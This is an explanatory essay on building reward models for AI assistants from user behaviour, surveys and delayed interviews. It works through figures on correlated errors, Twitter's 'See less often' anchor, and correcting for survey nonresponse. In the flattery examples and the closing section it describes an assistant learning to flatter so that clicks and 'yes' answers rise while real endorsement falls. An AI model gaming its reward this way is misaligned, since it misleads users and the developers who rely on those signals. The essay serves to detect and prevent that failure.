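When a developer can't simulate how advice turns out, the evidence has to come from users. Users click and return constantly, answer surveys occasionally, and almost never review a past conversation. A developer can combine these signals in one reward model, but first has to work out how strongly each one indicates that the user would endorse the answer on reflection.

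### A click, a "yes," or both

Suppose users would endorse 60% of an assistant's answers on reflection. They click on something in 50% of the answers they would endorse and in 40% of the others. When a survey asks whether an answer was good, they say "yes" to 80% of the answers they would endorse and 30% of the others. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Signal | Endorsed answers (600) | Other answers (400) | Chance of endorsement |
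|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 300 | 160 | 65% |
| "Yes" | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Both, if errors are independent | 240 | 48 | 83% |
| Both, if flattery causes both errors | 240 | 96 | 71% |

Each signal multiplies the odds of endorsement, which start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. A click multiplies them by 1.25 (50% divided by 40%) and a "yes" by 2.67 (80% divided by 30%). Multiplying by both gives odds of 5, or a probability of 83%. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that when users wouldn't endorse an answer, those who click are no more likely to say "yes" than those who don't.

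Flattery can make the errors in clicks and self-reports correlated. Someone who enjoys a compliment may click and say "yes," then think less of the answer a week later. In the last row, among users who wouldn't endorse the answer, 60% of those who click also say "yes," but only 10% of those who don't click do, which keeps the overall rates the same as before. A click and a "yes" together now give a 71% chance of endorsement, which is lower than for a "yes" when clicks are ignored. A "yes" without a click is now the best sign of endorsement, at 91% (240 endorsed answers out of 264).

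A developer who checked clicks and survey answers separately would miss the problem, because each is as accurate as before. It shows up only in AI responses that have both signals and where the developer also knows whether users endorse the response.

### Value as a hidden variable on Twitter

The calculation also needs rates that logs don't contain, such as how often people click on things they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, found a way to estimate these rates for Twitter. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences what people do. They used the "See less often" button, a rare but explicit signal that they call an anchor, to connect value to common behaviors such as clicks and replies.

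They applied the method to notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithms, such as an alert that several people had liked a tweet, and not to the main feed. The data covered three days and millions of users. The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else people have done, they press the button at different rates for things they value and things they don't.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect the other behaviors.
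- Once someone has pressed it, whether they opened the notification first makes no difference to the chance that they valued it.

For Twitter, the researchers went further and assumed that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. Every press then identifies an unvalued notification, and the researchers used these notifications as a sample of how people treat unvalued ones in general.

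Suppose people click on 1,000 notifications, 400 of which they don't value. They press "See less often" on 20 of those 400, and they had replied to one of the 20. If the 20 are typical of the 400, people replied to about 5% of the 400, or 20 notifications. If they replied to 200 notifications in all, they valued about 180 of them, so a notification that someone replied to has about a 90% chance of being one they valued.

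To get the figure of 400, the researchers assumed that people valued half of the notifications the algorithm chose and none of those that Twitter had sent at random. For example, if people click on 10% of the random notifications and 15% of the chosen ones, they must click on 20% of the ones they value, since 15% is halfway between 10% and 20%. The researchers call this a rough heuristic. People may click more on the chosen notifications because the algorithm has learned what attracts clicks, even if they don't value them more.

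The researchers say that changing the assumed starting figure of one half mostly rescales the scores, so it matters little for ranking. But a developer who wants to know the actual chance that a user values something would need to measure that figure.

### What the Twitter model found

The table shows the estimated chance that someone valued a notification, given one action they took. The two versions of the model differ only in whether clicking on or opening a notification can affect the chance of pressing "See less often."

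| Behavior | No effect allowed | Effect allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the notifications tab | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Favorited | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Turned off notifications | 0% | 0% |

In the first version, most behaviors lowered the estimate below the assumed 50%. The researchers found that people often looked at a tweet before choosing to see fewer like it, so clicks were common among the notifications they rejected. The model had treated those clicks as evidence that people click on things they dislike. An even simpler version assumed that all behaviors were independent once value was known, as in the 83% calculation above, and produced mostly negative probabilities, which are impossible.

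The model also learned from combinations of behaviors. Spending a long time in the app raised the estimate to 91% if the person had entered it by opening the notification, but the estimate was only 64% if they had clicked from the notifications tab. People who clicked from the tab were already using the app, so the notification probably wasn't why they stayed.

These results are plausible, but the researchers chose this version of the model partly because its results matched their expectations, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right. They suggested checking the scores against survey answers but didn't report doing so.

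The 93% figure for replies is especially doubtful. In Epstein and colleagues' later study of X, people's own values had almost no correlation with the values in posts they replied to. If some people reply angrily to notifications they don't value but never press the button, the notifications that people do reject with the button aren't typical of unvalued ones, and the model counts the angry replies as a sign of value. The button was available only in the notifications tab, so there is no direct evidence about people who open alerts from their home screen and never visit the tab.

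A chatbot developer would have to choose an anchor with similar care. Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against using Twitter's favorites as the anchor because people also favorite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Users of Meta's assistant likewise sent hearts when saying goodbye.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) note in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that the Twitter model is also limited because it estimates whether someone values an item but not how much. It would rank an answer that 90% of people find slightly useful above one that saves half of them a week of work. In the paper's mathematical model of a recommender, always showing popular items maximized engagement. Mixing in niche items that a few people love reduced engagement by about 0.1% but raised users' total benefit by 53%.

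### From one button to surveys

Later systems have mostly used survey answers to interpret behavior, which lets the developer choose the question, but few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that viewers answer fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, which works out to fewer than 100 answers per million views.

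If a developer simply adds survey answers to the training data, the clicks overwhelm them. Kuaishou's system therefore keeps a small, separate set of parameters for the answers and trains the main ranking model to move toward what they learn. The researchers report consistent gains in satisfaction in live tests. But the questionnaire appears only after someone watches seven seconds or half of a video, so it misses the videos that people reject fastest.

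To model Facebook users' interests, Meta added a small model that learns to predict survey answers from Meta's existing predictions of behavior and other information. When it predicted that a video matched someone's interests, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for Meta's earlier rule. In the live test, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. These ratings are a poor check on the system because it was built to raise them, and the same problem applies to thumbs-ups in OpenAI's user trial.

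Bakhshi and colleagues used such predictions cautiously, promoting a video only if the predicted chance that the user intended to return for similar posts was above 76%, and demoting it only if that chance was below 38%. They set these thresholds so that about 80% of promotions and 60% of demotions would be correct. They found that the survey answers shared little information with likes, comments or any other engagement signal, which is a good reason to run surveys but limits how well a model can predict the answers from behavior.

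*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a broader method that estimates separately how much an item enriches people and how much it tempts them. The method combines behavior with explicit feedback about the content and the user's alternatives.

### Satisfaction with AI overviews

Behavior is harder to interpret when an AI system answers a user's question directly. Many search engines now show an AI-generated summary above the usual links. If someone then spends a minute reading a linked page, the summary may have failed to answer their question, or it may have made them curious to learn more.

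*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tell such cases apart. The model receives the search query, the overview, and about four pieces of behavior, such as how long the overview was on screen, which links the person clicked and what they searched for next. It first explains each piece of behavior and marks it as a good, bad or neutral sign, then predicts the person's rating of the overview from 1 to 5.

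The researchers collected 6,589 rated searches from about 5,400 users of an unnamed company's search engine. They trained the model on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, with no user in both groups. During training, the model received rewards for accurate ratings and for matching a larger model's output on which pieces of behavior were most influential.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
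|---|---|---|
| Best correlation using only the query and overview | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Decision trees using behavior and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| The trained language model | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The first method was not trained on these users' ratings, so the table overstates the benefit of behavior. A fairer comparison uses an untrained model that made predictions with and without behavioral data. Adding the data raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41. In a laboratory study with 31 people, behavioral data raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.41.

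Behavior therefore adds useful information, but even the best predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings (0.46 squared). Like diaries, these predictions work better for averages than for individuals.

One example shows why the interpretation of behavior matters. A person searched for "Conference poster layout," had the overview on screen for 43 seconds, then searched for a two-column poster and a color scheme. A version of the model without the extra reward treated the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was thorough. The full version flagged the overview as possibly too wordy, which was the complaint the person had selected. Across all test searches, the full version identified at least one of the person's stated reasons 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the other version.

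The ratings came from people who chose to answer right after searching, so the model may also have learned to predict approval of false overviews. Wang and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a reward for training overviews, but they haven't tested this.

### Estimating who is paying attention

Self-reports can also be careless. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and a user in a hurry may click on one arbitrarily. A developer could catch this with paid annotators by repeating questions, but can't easily do so with users, because they choose what to ask.

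Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. Attentive users should pick the better model's answer more often than careless ones. Their formula is:

chance of picking the better model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a half-attentive user picks the better model 62% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time.

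The choices alone don't determine both μ and η. Someone who picks the better model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with a μ of 60%, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with a μ of 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users, who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and random picks stood in for carelessness. They then trained a language model on all of the choices or on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the original model:

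| Better model's win rate (μ) | Trained on all users | Estimated top 80% | Actual top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality. When they were equally good, careful and careless users both picked each model half the time, so the method couldn't tell careful users from careless ones.

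The simulation gave every attentive user the same taste, but real users' tastes differ. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter would remove their choices. Before discarding anyone's data, a developer could interview some of the users with low scores. Attentive users can also make choices they wouldn't endorse, such as picking the answer that flatters them.

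### Logs, surveys and delayed interviews

None of these studies checked its scores against judgments that people made later, knowing how things had turned out. A developer could do this by collecting three kinds of data:

| Data | Who provides it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral logs | All users | Cover every kind of conversation |
| Short surveys | A random sample of conversations, including abandoned ones | Add immediate judgments |
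| Delayed interviews with logs | A smaller random sample, including people who ignored the survey | Serve as the criterion for endorsement |

The interviews take place a week or more after the conversation, with the transcript at hand. If 5% of people answer the survey, 1,000 randomly chosen interviewees would include only about 50 who answered it. The developer could instead interview 500 people who answered and 500 who didn't, then weight the two groups to match their actual shares of users.

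The developer can now count endorsements for each combination of signals instead of assuming that the errors are independent. In the flattery example, about 168 of the 500 people who answered the survey would have clicked and said "yes," and about 120 of them (71%) would endorse the answer. The 95% confidence interval, about 65% to 78%, excludes the 83% that independent errors would give.

The developer uses these counts to turn each logged conversation into a training example for the reward model. An answer with a click and a "yes" gets a target of 71%, and an answer with only a click gets the share found in the interviews. The reward model learns to predict the target from the conversation and the answer alone, because a newly written answer has no clicks yet. If clicks mean different things in coding and in personal advice, the developer needs separate counts for each, which requires more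 interviews.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

Survey answers also need correcting, because some people are more willing to answer than others. The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 users after long conversations and 1,000 after short ones:

| Conversation | Answered | Said "yes" | Weight per answer | Weighted "yes" answers |
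|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Short | 50 | 25 | 20 | 500 |

The raw result is 205 out of 250, or 82%. Each answer after a long conversation stands for five people and each answer after a short one for 20, so the corrected figure is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%.

In practice, people differ in many ways at once, so developers train a model to estimate each person's chance of answering. *USM* (2024) describes a recommender with a separate estimate for each type of survey, and Bakhshi and colleagues based their estimates on age, region, activity and time on the platform. A Google study, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), found that weights based on such estimates helped most for groups with low response rates and didn't hurt the others. Ranking by the corrected predictions also raised satisfaction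 in live tests.

Weighting can correct only for differences that the developer has recorded. If annoyed users ignore the survey after short conversations and contented users answer it, giving each contented user's answer a weight of 20 doesn't reduce the error. Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant doesn't solve this either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that answering is still optional and that the two versions may prompt different people to answer. The correction has failed if, in the interviews, people who ignored the survey endorse far fewer of the assistant's answers than the weighted survey predicts.

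Some people will refuse the interview too, so the developer should pay participants and report how many refuse. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* describes a news recommender whose builders got very few answers to their weekly surveys and were considering incentives. They couldn't rely on clicks instead, because many readers of their newsletter only look at the headlines.

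### Testing on new people, and testing again

The developer should set aside some of the interviewees before building the reward model and use none of their data until the final test. Setting aside only some of each person's conversations isn't enough. If a user says "yes" to everything, a model trained on their earlier answers can predict the next one without learning what makes an AI response good.

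The final test should check whether the reward model's scores match how often people endorse the answers. Of the answers it scores at about 80%, people should endorse roughly 80%. The developer should check this separately for short and long conversations and for different uses.

As with Meta's hearts, passing such a test before training isn't enough. Suppose the errors were independent at first, and the developer rewarded answers likely to get both a click and a "yes." If the assistant learned to flatter, the number of answers with both signals could rise from 288 to 336 per 1,000, as in the first example. That would look like a 17% improvement, but users would still endorse 600 of the 1,000. The reward model would still give answers with both signals an 83% chance of being endorsed, when the true figure had fallen to 71%.

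To catch this, the developer has to interview a new sample of people about conversations with the new version after each round of training. A randomly chosen group of users should keep the old version for comparison. Reliably detecting a fall in endorsement from 60% to 50% would take about 400 interviews per version, and detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500. A developer who conducts only a few hundred interviews would probably miss the smaller fall, and several such falls in a row could add up to a large one. The developer should therefore also compare endorsement of the new version with endorsement of the version from several rounds earlier. If endorsement has fallen while the reward model's scores have risen, the developer should stop training on those scores and use the new interviews to recalibrate them.
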